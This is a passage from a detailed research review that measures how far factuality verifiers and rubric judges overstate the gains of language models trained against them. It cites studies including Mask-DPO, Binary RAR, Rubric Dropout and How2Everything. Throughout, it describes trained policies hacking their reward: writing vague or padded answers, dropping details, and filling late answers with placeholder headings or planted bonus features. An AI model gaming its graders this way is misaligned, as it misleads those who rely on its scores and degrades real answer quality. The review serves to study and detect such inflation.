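The researchers conclude from the two checks that the improvements are "not the result of exploitation of our evaluation protocol". The gains measured by human annotators support this for most of the improvement. They don't rule out that the model also learned something about what passes FActScore, and the biography figures suggest that it did. The data do support the narrower claim in the caption to the human results, that the models do not suffer from "extreme reward overoptimization".

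### Summaries rewarded for entailment

The second comparison comes from summarisation, where a model must keep to a source article instead of to the facts of the world. A text entails a statement if a reader of the text would conclude that the statement is true. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained T5, an 11-billion-parameter model, to summarise BBC news articles in a single sentence. A separate classifier estimated the probability that the article entailed the summary, and the policy's reward was

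reward = (1 − α) · log Pr(entailed) + α · log(*π*₀/*π*)

where *π*₀ and *π* are the probabilities that the starting model and the current policy give to the summary. The second term keeps the policy near its starting point. One version used α = 0.1 and another used α = 0.2, which holds the policy back more and also came with less random sampling. The researchers used the classifier a third way too, to filter the data for ordinary supervised training. The same classifier then supplied the headline score, the share of summaries it judged to be entailed, so the evaluation was circular.

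The human check on the summaries was more careful than the one on biographies. Eleven paid raters, who received two pages of instructions and trained on ten examples, judged summaries of 100 test articles. Three raters judged each summary and answered "no" if anything in it went even slightly beyond the article. All three agreed on 60% of the summaries. The last column of the table shows the result of the same minimum calculation used for the biographies, treating the raters' answers as the truth.

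| Model | Raters: supported | Classifier: entailed | Inflation of the gain | Minimum false acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3% | 63.9% | | 50% |
| Trained on filtered data | 31.3% | 74.5% | 6.6 points | 63% |
| Rewarded, α = 0.2 | 39.0% | 83.2% | 7.5 points | 72% |
| Rewarded, α = 0.1 | 56.6% | 94.7% | 1.4 points | 88% |

The policy with α = 0.1 shows the least inflation, even though it moved furthest from its starting point. The raters found that its share of supported summaries more than doubled, rising 29.3 points, while the classifier's score rose 30.7. But the classifier's score started at 63.9%, so it could not have risen more than 36.1 points. Once a verifier's score nears 100%, it has little room to rise faster than the true rate, so subtracting one gain from the other makes the verifier look better than it is. After training, the classifier accepted at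 least 88% of the policy's summaries that the raters rejected.

The minimum rates are approximate, because the classifier's scores cover the whole test set and the raters saw only 100 articles. By majority vote, the raters rejected 39 of the 100 summaries from the α = 0.1 policy. Roit and colleagues read the rejected summaries and found that the problem in 28 was a small addition, such as a name, number, place or job title that was not in the article. The classifier had accepted most of these 28. One summary called Kevin O'Malley an ambassador, which was true but not stated in the article. The researchers suspect that the classifier used what it had learned about the world as well as the article. They note that the policy can't learn to avoid errors that the classifier doesn't detect.

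The published margins are about ±5 points on each human percentage, which gives about ±7 on a gain. Inflation of 7.5 points is borderline even with these margins, and the real uncertainty is larger because they are calculated as if the three ratings of each summary came from three different summaries. The rise from 27.3% to 56.6% is still too big to be noise.

Some of the improvement came from writing less specific summaries. The researchers examined 60 cases in which the α = 0.2 policy changed a summary during training and the classifier's verdict changed, nearly always from rejection to acceptance. In 27 of them, the policy had dropped a detail, such as the reason for an arrest. In 13, it had replaced a detail with something broader, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about astronauts. Raters still judged that 78% of the α = 0.1 policy's summaries captured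 the main idea, up from 62% for the starting model. A version of T5 with only 220 million parameters went much further, raising its entailment score by writing summaries half as long as the reference ones.

### A verifier consulted during writing

A system can also optimise against a verifier without any training. *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes EWE, a system that pauses while it writes to check new sentences with VeriScore's models. If a sentence contains an unsupported claim, EWE deletes it, adds the evidence to a memory that the language model can use, and writes the sentence again. False sentences that VeriScore accepts stay in the text. If the rewriting always succeeded, VeriScore would give the finished text a perfect score however many errors it had missed.

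VeriScore also graded the results. EWE, running on Llama-3.1-70B, scored 0.9 to 5.9 points higher on VeriScore's F1 than the same model with retrieved passages alone.

Chen, Li and colleagues asked six annotators whether VeriScore still agreed with people on text written in this way. The annotators saw one sentence at a time along with the full response, and could search the web. They were to call a sentence factual only if they found sources for every claim in it. The researchers collected 120 annotations and set aside 25 in which the annotator could not decide, often because the sentence made no claim. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.61 for the model with retrieved passages and 0.65 for EWE. Since agreement had not fallen, they concluded that EWE had made the text more factual.

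The sample is too small to support that conclusion. If the 95 usable annotations were split evenly between the two systems, the 95% margin of error on each kappa would be about ±0.2, so agreement could have fallen noticeably without the study detecting it. The annotations also don't provide a human estimate of the gain, because the researchers chose sentences so that different numbers of VeriScore-rejected claims were equally represented. This is sensible for testing agreement, but it removes the difference in error rates between the two systems from the sample.

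Kappa, like overall accuracy, can stay the same while a verifier accepts more false sentences. If half the sentences are true, kappa is 0.60 when the verifier accepts 80% of the true sentences and 20% of the false ones, and it is still 0.60 when the verifier accepts 98% and 38%.

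## What do different automatic verifiers say about the same trained models?

A second automatic verifier costs much less than human annotators, and a few papers report scores from two verifiers for the same trained model. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the most informative of these because both verifiers graded answers to the same questions and only one had supplied the training data. The model gained 28 points under the training verifier and 6 under the other. The difference between these gains overstates how much the training verifier inflates the improvement, because the two verifiers use very different scales.

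### How Mask-DPO uses its verifier

*ANAH-v2* (Gu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) describes the training verifier, a 7-billion-parameter model of the same name that judges an answer one sentence at a time. It first decides whether a sentence contains any facts. If so, it picks out the relevant part of a reference document and labels the sentence as correct, contradicted or unverifiable. The score is the share of sentences without a hallucination, and sentences with no facts count towards that share.

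ANAH-v2 was trained mostly on labels from its own earlier versions. The first version learned from about 12,000 sentences with human-checked labels. It then labeled a larger set of answers to train the next version, and the final version learned from 822,520 sentences. At each stage the model labeled each sentence several times and kept the majority verdict, which removes random errors but passes persistent ones on to the next version. The final version agreed with human-checked labels on 89.55% of test sentences.

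For Mask-DPO, Llama-3.1-8B wrote 32 answers to each training question, and the answers with the highest and lowest ANAH-v2 scores formed a preference pair. Ordinary DPO would make the whole preferred answer more likely, including its false sentences. Mask-DPO ignores the sentences that ANAH-v2 rejected in the preferred answer and those it accepted in the lower-scoring answer. ANAH-v2 therefore determines both which answers are paired and which of their sentences count in training. The training set had 8,046 questions about people, places, events and things, and the 177 test questions covered other topics.

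### The same answers under two verifiers

The table compares the two verifiers on the test questions. The ANAH-v2 counts appear to be totals over the test set, while the FActScore counts are averages per answer.

| | Before training | After Mask-DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANAH-v2, correct sentences | 461 | 547.6 | +19% |
| ANAH-v2, incorrect sentences | 476 | 161.4 | −66% |
| ANAH-v2 score | 49.19% | 77.53% | +28.34 points |
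| FActScore, correct facts | 5.95 | 5.90 | −1% |
| FActScore, incorrect facts | 21.29 | 18.59 | −13% |
| FActScore score | 19.43% | 25.56% | +6.13 points |

Both verifiers counted fewer errors after training. ANAH-v2's count of incorrect sentences fell by two-thirds, but FActScore's count of incorrect facts fell by only about an eighth. ANAH-v2's count of correct sentences also rose, while FActScore's count of correct facts hardly changed.

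Sentences without facts may explain part of this. The paper prints answers about the hei-tiki, a Māori neck pendant, from before and after training. The trained model's answer ends with "I hope this helps you understand what a hei-tiki is!", which the untrained model's answer lacks. ANAH-v2 should count that sentence as correct, while FActScore has no fact to extract from it. The paper doesn't report how many sentences ANAH-v2 labeled as having no facts, so the size of this effect is unknown.

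Even the 6-point gain depends on how the scores are averaged. FActScore averages over answers, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. Dividing the average number of supported facts by the average total number of facts instead gives 5.95/27.24, or 21.8%, before training and 5.90/24.49, or 24.1%, after it, a gain of only 2.2 points. The improvement was probably concentrated in the answers with few facts.

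### Putting both gains on one scale

If a verifier's error rates are fixed, the gain it measures is the true gain multiplied by *s* − *f*, so FActScore might show a smaller gain simply because its *s* − *f* is smaller. The spread of other models' scores under each verifier gives a scale for comparing the gains. Gu and colleagues' results include nine open models, with 6 to 72 billion parameters, that the researchers did not train for factuality. Their scores range from 27.79% to 53.44% under ANAH-v2, a spread of 25.65 points, and from 10.42% to 21.92% under FActScore, a spread of 11.50 points.

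If *s* − *f* is the same for every model, it multiplies both the gain and the spread, so it cancels in their ratio, and the two verifiers should give similar ratios. The next table makes this comparison for Mask-DPO and two other policies trained from the same Llama model. FactTune is the DPO method of Tian and colleagues, with pairs chosen by FActScore. Plain DPO uses pairs chosen by ANAH-v2 but without the mask.

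| Policy | Training verifier | ANAH-v2 gain | Gain ÷ spread | FActScore gain | Gain ÷ spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactTune | FActScore | 7.64 | 0.30 | 3.24 | 0.28 |
| Plain DPO | ANAH-v2 | 19.25 | 0.75 | 4.00 | 0.35 |
| Mask-DPO | ANAH-v2 | 28.34 | 1.10 | 6.13 | 0.53 |

Under ANAH-v2, Mask-DPO gains 28.3 points, more than the spread between the worst and best untrained models. Under FActScore, its gain is 0.53 of the corresponding spread. The same fraction of the ANAH-v2 spread would be 13.7 points, so on this calculation FActScore leaves about half of the 28.3-point gain unconfirmed. Plain DPO shows a mismatch of the same proportion, which suggests that the mismatch comes from training on ANAH-v2's verdicts and not from the mask.

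FactTune is the reverse case, since FActScore is its training verifier. If training had inflated its FActScore gain, that gain would be the larger of the two, but the ratios are nearly equal. This is mildly reassuring about FActScore and about the rescaling, which gives matching figures for one trained policy. However, FactTune's gain was small, so the policy had little chance to exploit its training verifier.

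The rescaling is still rough, because a spread depends on the highest and lowest of the nine scores and on which models the researchers included. Using the standard deviation of the nine scores avoids relying on the two extremes and gives similar proportions. Mask-DPO's gain is then 3.3 standard deviations under ANAH-v2 and 1.5 under FActScore. The assumption that *s* − *f* is constant is harder to defend, because Fiedler found that *s* − *f* differed greatly between two models that nobody had trained against the judges.

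The two verifiers also judge units of different sizes. The untrained model's answers contain about five facts per sentence, and ANAH-v2 should reject a sentence if any one of them is wrong. If each fact is independently right with probability *q*, a sentence is right with probability *q*⁵. A sentence score of 49% then corresponds to *q* = 87%, and 78% to *q* = 95%, so a rise of 28 points in correct sentences could come from a rise of 8 points in correct facts. Converting all the ANAH-v2 scores this way lowers Mask-DPO's ratio from 1.10 to 0.76, and FactTune's from 0.30 to 0.24.

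Sampling error could explain the remaining difference. The trained models' scores are averages over five runs, but the paper gives no confidence intervals. If the change in FActScore on a single question has a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% margin on the average over 177 questions is ±3.7 points. Mask-DPO's FActScore ratio could then be anywhere from 0.21 to 0.85, a range that includes 0.76 but not 1.10. Some inflation is therefore likely, but it could range from slight to more than half of the reported gain.

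FActScore's results are not ground truth either. It accepted about a fifth of the untrained model's facts, while ANAH-v2 accepted half of the model's sentences, even though a sentence passes only if every fact in it is right. Unless many of the accepted sentences contain few or no facts, at least one verifier's estimate of the model's accuracy is badly wrong.

### Was the reward hacked?

Gu and colleagues included FActScore because they worried about reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward by exploiting flaws in how the reward is measured. FActScore also ranked Mask-DPO above FactTune and all nine untrained models, including a Llama model almost nine times its size. Gu and colleagues conclude that the reward model "has not been overly and seriously hacked".

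This seems right for serious hacking, since the FActScore score did not fall as the gold score eventually did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The results on biographies are even better evidence. The training questions did not include this task, and only FActScore graded it, because nobody had trained ANAH-v2 to check biographies. Mask-DPO's score on biographies rose from 30.29% to 39.39%. Incorrect facts per biography fell from 31.57 to 15.24, but correct facts also fell, from 16.83 to 12.16, so the model became more accurate partly by writing less.

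Gu and colleagues' second argument is weaker. Plain DPO scored higher than FactTune under both verifiers, even though FactTune had trained on FActScore's preferences, and they take this to rule out reward hacking. But plain DPO's lead was 11.61 points under ANAH-v2 and only 0.76 under FActScore. Dividing the average counts reverses the order under FActScore, with 24.4% for FactTune and 23.1% for plain DPO. The two policies are about level under FActScore, and the large difference appears only under ANAH-v2, the verifier used to train plain DPO.

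Both arguments rely on rankings, and a verifier can rank models correctly while exaggerating the gap between them. *Verify with Caution* (2025) examined verifiers that judge whether a document supports a claim. When human labels showed that one system was significantly better than another, none of these verifiers significantly favored the worse one. But they relied heavily on shared wording, and on summaries and long answers they caught only about half of the unsupported claims whose wording closely matched the document. If ANAH-v2 and FActScore share this weakness, a policy could score higher on both by imitating the wording of reference texts.

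Gu and colleagues are more cautious in the paper's appendix, where they call their result "somewhat exaggerated" because the same model built the preference data and graded the answers. They also say that reward hacking "cannot be completely avoided". Many of their other findings still rest on ANAH-v2's scores alone. These include Mask-DPO's lead over FLAME, another factuality training method (77.53% versus 62.96%), and the conclusion that adding training topics helps more than adding questions per topic.

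In one of these experiments, the researchers sampled several answers per question and kept the one rated most factual, apparently by ANAH-v2 itself. With 16 answers per question, this selection raised the untrained model's score from 47.79% to 73.38%, slightly above the trained model's 70.67% for a single answer. When both models had the same number of attempts, the trained model scored higher, even with 256. Gu and colleagues read this as a sign that training had changed the model's internal knowledge. But a model that had learned to write sentences ANAH-v2 accepts would also score higher, and the researchers did not grade these answers with FActScore.

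### A VeriScore-trained policy under another pipeline

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, tested the other common kind of training, online reinforcement learning. Their method, Binary RAR, gives an answer a reward of 1 if a language model finds no contradiction between the whole answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. As a baseline, they trained the same Qwen3 models with a VeriScore reward, following the method of Chen and colleagues. Qwen3-32B extracted and checked the claims during this training.

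In the evaluation, GPT-4.1 extracted the claims, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini checked them against retrieved passages about the subject of the prompt. These models and passages differed from those used in training, but VeriScore training used the same written instructions for extracting and checking claims, so the evaluation was not fully separate from it.

Under this pipeline, the share of unsupported claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies fell from 76.2% to 51.7% after training with the VeriScore reward. On WildHallucinations, a set of prompts about many kinds of people, places and things, it fell from 47.6% to 29.5%. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, the share on biographies fell from 81.9% to 61.1%. The models in this pipeline were not used in training, so these large gains make it unlikely that the policy had mainly learned quirks of Qwen3-32B.

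The results don't show how much VeriScore would have exaggerated the gain. Calculating that also requires the training verifier's scores for the same models, and Chen, Asai and colleagues report only the gain under the GPT-4.1 pipeline, 24.5 points of precision on biographies. If the training verifier's score for the same biographies rose by 44.5 points, for example, the inflation would be 20 points. The gains that Chen and colleagues report under VeriScore can't replace the missing scores, because they come from a different policy and different prompts. Even a comparison using both verifiers' scores would have to account for differences in scale, as with Mask-DPO.

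For anyone choosing a model, the missing number matters less than the reported one. General answer quality also matters, and the VeriScore policy did worse on it. Qwen3-8B's win rate fell from 54.7% to 42.2% on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares a policy's answers with those of a reference model. Its score on ArenaHard, a similar test, fell from 18.7 to 14.9. Chen, Asai and colleagues had stopped this training run after 1,000 steps, half the usual number, to limit such damage.

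They attribute the decline to reward hacking. The policy wrote broad statements that are hard to get wrong and added true information nobody had asked for. A second factuality verifier can't detect either problem, because the claims are true and an accurate verifier should accept them. Amatya and colleagues likewise note that VeriScore gives credit for supported claims that are irrelevant or repeated. The description of the baseline doesn't mention the judge model that Chen and colleagues included in their reward, so the decline may be partly due to a simpler reward than the original.

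Binary RAR did better on both measures, with 45.8% unsupported claims on biographies and a win rate of 53.9%. The shared instructions should, if anything, have favored the VeriScore policy, which makes this ranking more credible. But Binary RAR's lead ranged from 0.3 points for Qwen3-8B on WildHallucinations to 14.6 for Qwen3-4B on biographies. When the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weaker, the policy also exploited the binary reward by writing very short, uninformative answers.

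### The same two methods under VeriScore

*Only Say What You Know* repeated both reinforcement learning methods in 2026 as baselines for its own method, using five models and five prompt sets. It graded everything with VeriScore running on GPT-5, so the grading is close to circular for the policies trained with VeriScore, whereas the Binary RAR policies were trained on a different kind of verdict. The table shows percentages averaged over the five prompt sets.

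| Model | F1, untrained | F1, VeriScore reward | F1, Binary RAR | Precision, untrained | Precision, VeriScore reward | Precision, Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.60 | 59.93 | 59.73 | 55.09 | 55.51 | 54.92 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.63 | 65.16 | 65.76 | 60.24 | 60.30 | 62.68 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.49 | 69.15 | 68.48 | 62.72 | 64.94 | 63.84 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.78 | 59.47 | 60.08 | 56.39 | 54.43 | 54.59 |
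| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.51 | 67.95 | 68.10 | 62.90 | 63.02 | 62.61 |

Binary RAR no longer consistently beats the VeriScore reward. It has higher F1 on three of the five models and higher precision on two. The F1 differences are all below 0.7 points, too small to rank the two methods without repeated training runs.

The gains have also mostly disappeared in the 2026 results. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's precision on biographies rose from 23.8% to 48.3% with the VeriScore reward and to 54.2% with Binary RAR. In the 2026 results, it falls from 30.7% to 29.7% and 29.6%, respectively. Circular evaluation can't explain this, because grading with a relative of the training verifier should make the VeriScore policy look better.

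More likely, the two groups trained quite different policies under the same names. The 2026 paper gives the reward formulas for its baselines but not the length of training or the weight on detail, and a team has less reason to tune a rival method carefully than its own. Mask-DPO's two scores are for the same answers, so any disagreement must come from the verifiers. Between these two groups, however, both the verifier and the training run differ, and the published numbers can't separate their effects.

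The Llama results also show why F1 alone can mislead. With the VeriScore reward, Llama-3.1-8B gained 6.4 points of F1 but only 0.1 points of precision. The F1 gain came from recall, which rose from 67.7% to 80.6% because the policy made more supported claims. Because precision barely changed, the policy must have made more unsupported claims too. F1 values from different papers are also not comparable, because *K* depends on which models each paper compares. Amatya and colleagues found that changing this pool of models can move F1 by more than 10 points for identical answers.

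*Only Say What You Know* proposes a method that trains a policy to mark each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to build the final answer from the reliable steps. The method outperformed both baselines on every model. For Qwen3-8B, its first training stage raised precision from 60.24% to 70.84%. But VeriScore had supplied the reliability labels, so this evaluation is circular too, and the lead over Binary RAR is its least secure result. The method also outperformed the baselines on PopQA and GPQA, two question sets with answer keys, which provides some independent support, but only for short answers.

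Changing only the evidence can also reorder the methods. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked the claims in biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article, precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that write long answers, and the ranking changed.

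## How large is the inflation where it has been measured directly?

To track how inflation develops, researchers need two judges to score the same answers at several points during training, with only one judge supplying the reward. Mask-DPO used two verifiers but scored the model only before and after training. The clearest measurements come from other open-ended tasks, such as medical advice, scientific explanation and how-to instructions, for which several groups published both judges' scores in 2026.

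Most of these studies use rubric rewards. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. For a question about pregnancy, one criterion might be that the answer says plasma volume rises more than red cell mass. A language model judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion, as a claim verifier does on each claim, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. We can therefore define *s* and *f* as before, with criteria in place of claims.

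The sizes of these effects may not carry over to claim verifiers. A rubric exists before the policy writes anything, whereas a policy graded by a claim verifier chooses its own claims and can drift towards the ones that pass, which probably makes the verifier easier to exploit. On the other hand, a claim verifier checks each claim against retrieved text, while a rubric judge has only the answer and its own knowledge, so vague wording may satisfy the rubric judge more easily. The studies are therefore more useful for showing when inflation grows or stays small than for predicting its size.

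### A weak and a strong judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in separate runs on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts. They did each run twice with identical settings, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate and more expensive to run. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored saved versions of each policy but supplied no rewards.

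Before training, the researchers compared both judges with the panel's majority vote on the untrained model's answers. GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge, agreed on 92.1% in both fields. The weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of all medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria. The untrained model failed about three-quarters of the medical criteria and more than two-thirds of the science ones, so the weak judge's false acceptance rate, the share of failed criteria it credited, was roughly 14% in medicine and 28% in science.

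To follow what happened next, the researchers defined an exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check, and asked how many of these the panel rejected:

exploitation rate = Σ *w*·*N*·*J* / Σ *w*·*N*

The sums run over all criteria for 300 test prompts, and *w* is a criterion's weight. *N* is 1 if the training judge has newly credited the criterion and 0 otherwise. *J* is 1 if all three panel members reject the criterion and 0 if even one does not, so the researchers regard the rate as a lower bound.

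| Training run | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong judge | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak-judge runs, the panel unanimously rejected about two-thirds of the new credits in medicine and three-quarters in science. Using a larger policy did not avoid the problem. When the researchers repeated the medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rejection rate again started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

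The exploitation rate can rise even if the judge isn't making more mistakes. Each answer differs a little from the last, so some criteria gain credit by accident at every check. Suppose that at an early check, 20 criteria gain credit through real improvement and 10 by accident, a rate of 33%. If a later check has only 5 real improvements and still 10 accidental credits, the rate is 67%. The panel's own scores are therefore better evidence than this rate of how the policy changed.

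In medicine, the panel's score for the weak-judge policy rose from 24.6% to 37.9% by step 250, then fell to 36.0% by step 450. In science, it rose from 30.2% to 35.7%, then fell to 35.3%. Training against the weak judge improved the policy, and most of the improvement lasted. But the weak judge's own score kept rising until the end or very near it, so anyone relying on that score would have seen steady progress for about 200 steps in which the panel's score did not improve.

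Results were similar on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The untrained model scored 21.4%. The weak-judge policy peaked at 29.3% at step 200 and fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain, although the loss is given as a quarter in the paper's text. The strong-judge policy reached 31.9% and finished at 31.6%. At the last checkpoint, the weak-judge policy had improved about 60% as much as the strong-judge policy.

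The researchers ran each configuration only once, so they don't know how much these curves would vary between runs. They also checked the panel against pass-or-fail labels from medical and science experts, using macro-F1, which averages a judge's F1 on passes and on fails. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The weak judge scored only a few points lower, with 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, yet the scores it gave became badly misleading during training.

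The strong judge scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel members, so when the panel rejects 15% to 28% of the judge's new credits, it may be wrong about as often as the judge. The experts labeled answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not by the trained policies, so the check also doesn't show whether training changed the panel's error rates.

### How the weak judge went wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain all 53,447 credits that the panel unanimously rejected, and a smaller model sorted the explanations. In 36% of cases, a criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer had left unsaid or unexplained. In the remaining 29%, it matched too loosely, for instance by accepting a related concept or an answer on the right general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these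 errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training.

Claim verifiers can make at least two of these mistakes. A verifier could accept a claim about the place and year of a birth after finding evidence for only one of them. Accepting Bergen as Halla Brenning's birthplace is an example of loose matching. Claim verifiers are less likely to credit unstated content, because they start from statements the policy has made.

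The researchers also tested a warning sign that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write ten answers per question, and measured how much less probable those answers became when they removed the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. Within each run, this measure correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and it reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel score's peak. In the three medical runs with the weak judge, picking the checkpoint with the highest training reward instead would have lowered the panel score by less than 2 points. The method has no direct counterpart in claim verification, where there is no list of desired claims to put in the prompt.

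### Scores that move in opposite directions

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found larger losses with the same weak judge. They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini supplying the reward. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded each model's answers to prompts from other benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. Claude Sonnet costs about 20 times as much per token, so they used it only for these checks.

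In medicine, the 8-billion-parameter model's scores from Claude and GPT-4o-mini rose together at first. Claude's score then peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points, so the inflation is 15 points.

The next table gives Claude's scores for the three model sizes. The late figures are averages over steps 400 to 600.

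| Model | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |

Picking the highest of 30 noisy scores slightly overstates the peak, but not by enough to explain losses of 16 to 22 points in science. On the training task, GPT-4o-mini was by then giving the 8B policy 98% of the possible reward in medicine and 95% in science.

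Yang and colleagues rely on the direction of the two curves rather than the size of the gap, because a fixed bias could also produce a gap. If both judges' error rates were fixed, the two scores would rise and fall together. At least one judge's error rates must therefore have changed, though the researchers acknowledge that the curves alone don't show which.

The answers suggest that the error was mainly GPT-4o-mini's. Late in training, they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfy criteria about structure but add little content. In science, every late answer hit the length limit. In a criterion-by-criterion comparison, GPT-4o-mini rejected at most 3.1% of the criteria that Claude accepted, so nearly all the disagreement came from GPT-4o-mini accepting criteria that Claude rejected.

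The science losses are much larger than the half-point drop that Mahmoud and colleagues' panel recorded, even though GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward in both studies. The studies used different base models and different tests. The panel scored answers to new prompts from the training collection, whereas Claude scored answers to a different benchmark. Habits that still earn some real credit under the training rubrics may earn much less under rubrics written for another purpose.

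The paper's remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so that no single shortcut earns a reward every time. With half the criteria left out, the 8B model's score late in training was 30.1% instead of 28.2% in medicine and 57.4% instead of 50.4% in science. Its peak score hardly changed in medicine and rose by about 2 points in science. But GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, still scored the policies 38 points higher than Claude did in medicine and 30 points higher in science, so the method slowed the decline without making its scores trustworthy.

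### Planted biases

In those experiments, a stronger model stands in for the truth. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead planted the error themselves, which made part of the inflation directly observable. They added a bonus of 0.5 to a judge's ordinary score whenever an answer showed a chosen feature, such as particular words, a set format or self-praise. Because they recorded the score and the bonus separately, they could see how much of a rising reward came from the bonus.

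Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight combinations of task and feature. The reward kept climbing while the ordinary score flattened or fell. Exploitation began between step 68 and step 478, depending on the run. It started sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers, because training then reinforced it along with the good content. The researchers suspect that in the other two combinations the model produced the feature too rarely to discover the bonus.

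If claim verifiers behave the same way, the most worrying errors are those the policy already triggers before training, in otherwise good answers. Naming a place that a person had some connection with probably triggers this kind of error. A short training run can also show no inflation because the policy hasn't yet produced answers that trigger the verifier's flaw.

### A gain that mostly survives

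*How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports the most reassuring results. A model writes a fixed number of steps towards a practical goal, such as glazing nuts in a slow cooker. A judge compares the steps with a procedure taken from the web and looks for any critical failure, a fault that would prevent someone from reaching the goal. The score is the share of the model's procedures that have no critical failure.

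The judge, How2Judge, is an 8-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained on GPT-5's verdicts. It supplied the main reward during reinforcement learning, alongside smaller checks on format and length. The main result, that three models improved by more than 10 points, is circular because How2Judge also graded it, but the researchers had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro regrade the same answers. The percentages in the table are shares of the gain measured with How2Judge.

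| Model | How2Judge gain | GPT-5 gain | Gemini 2.5 Pro gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.23 | 9.15 (69%) | 9.17 (69%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.10 | 8.76 (87%) | 8.03 (80%) |
| Olmo-3-7B | 10.58 | 11.09 (105%) | 6.77 (64%) |

Across the three models, 86% of the total gain remains when GPT-5 is the grader and 71% when Gemini is. The test set has 7,000 goals, so the sampling error on each gain is below 2 points, too small to explain the largest shortfalls.

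Gemini's shortfall could simply reflect a difference in scale, because Gemini is much stricter than How2Judge. It passed only 13.5% to 20.1% of the untrained models' procedures, a spread of 6.6 points, while the spread for the same three models was 11.2 points under How2Judge and 12.0 under GPT-5. If each gain is divided by its judge's spread, as with Mask-DPO, Gemini's gains are 9% to 36% larger than How2Judge's, and GPT-5's are 65% to 98% as large as How2Judge's. However, three models are too few for a reliable scale.

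GPT-5's confirmation is weaker evidence than Gemini's, because How2Judge learned from GPT-5 and agrees with it on 90.5% of test cases. Comparing their scores would not reveal inflation caused by any blind spot How2Judge picked up from GPT-5. Human annotators also checked the judges, but only on 200 procedures, none of them written by the trained policies. How2Judge matched the majority of three annotators 80.5% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 83.0% of the time.

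Several design choices may have kept the inflation small. Chang and colleagues found early on that rewriting a procedure in more words could raise its score without changing its content, so they rewarded answers for staying near the length of the reference procedure. In preliminary runs without that reward, How2Judge's scores rose by 24.1 points for Qwen3-4B and 28.5 for Qwen3-8B, with answers 34% and 53% longer than the references. The researchers attribute these larger gains to padding, though the paper gives only How2Judge's scores for those runs. The policies also had less opportunity to find flaws in the judge, because each training run involved roughly 32,000 scored answers, compared with about a million in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs.

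### When the second judge is wrong too

These studies all assume that an outside judge's score measures real improvement. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a case in which that assumption failed badly. They used GPT-OSS-120B as a gold judge that scored answers from 0 to 9, then trained smaller judges to imitate it. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others, trained on the gold judge's reasoning as well as its scores, wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers then trained policies against each small judge.

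Policies trained against the judges without reasoning followed the pattern Gao and colleagues found for learned reward models. Most reached the top score from their training judge, while the gold judge's score rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it. But policies trained against reasoning judges with 4 or 8 billion parameters also earned very high scores from the gold judge.

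The judges' agreement with the gold judge before training would not have predicted this difference. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge had scored 0.88 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge 0.86.

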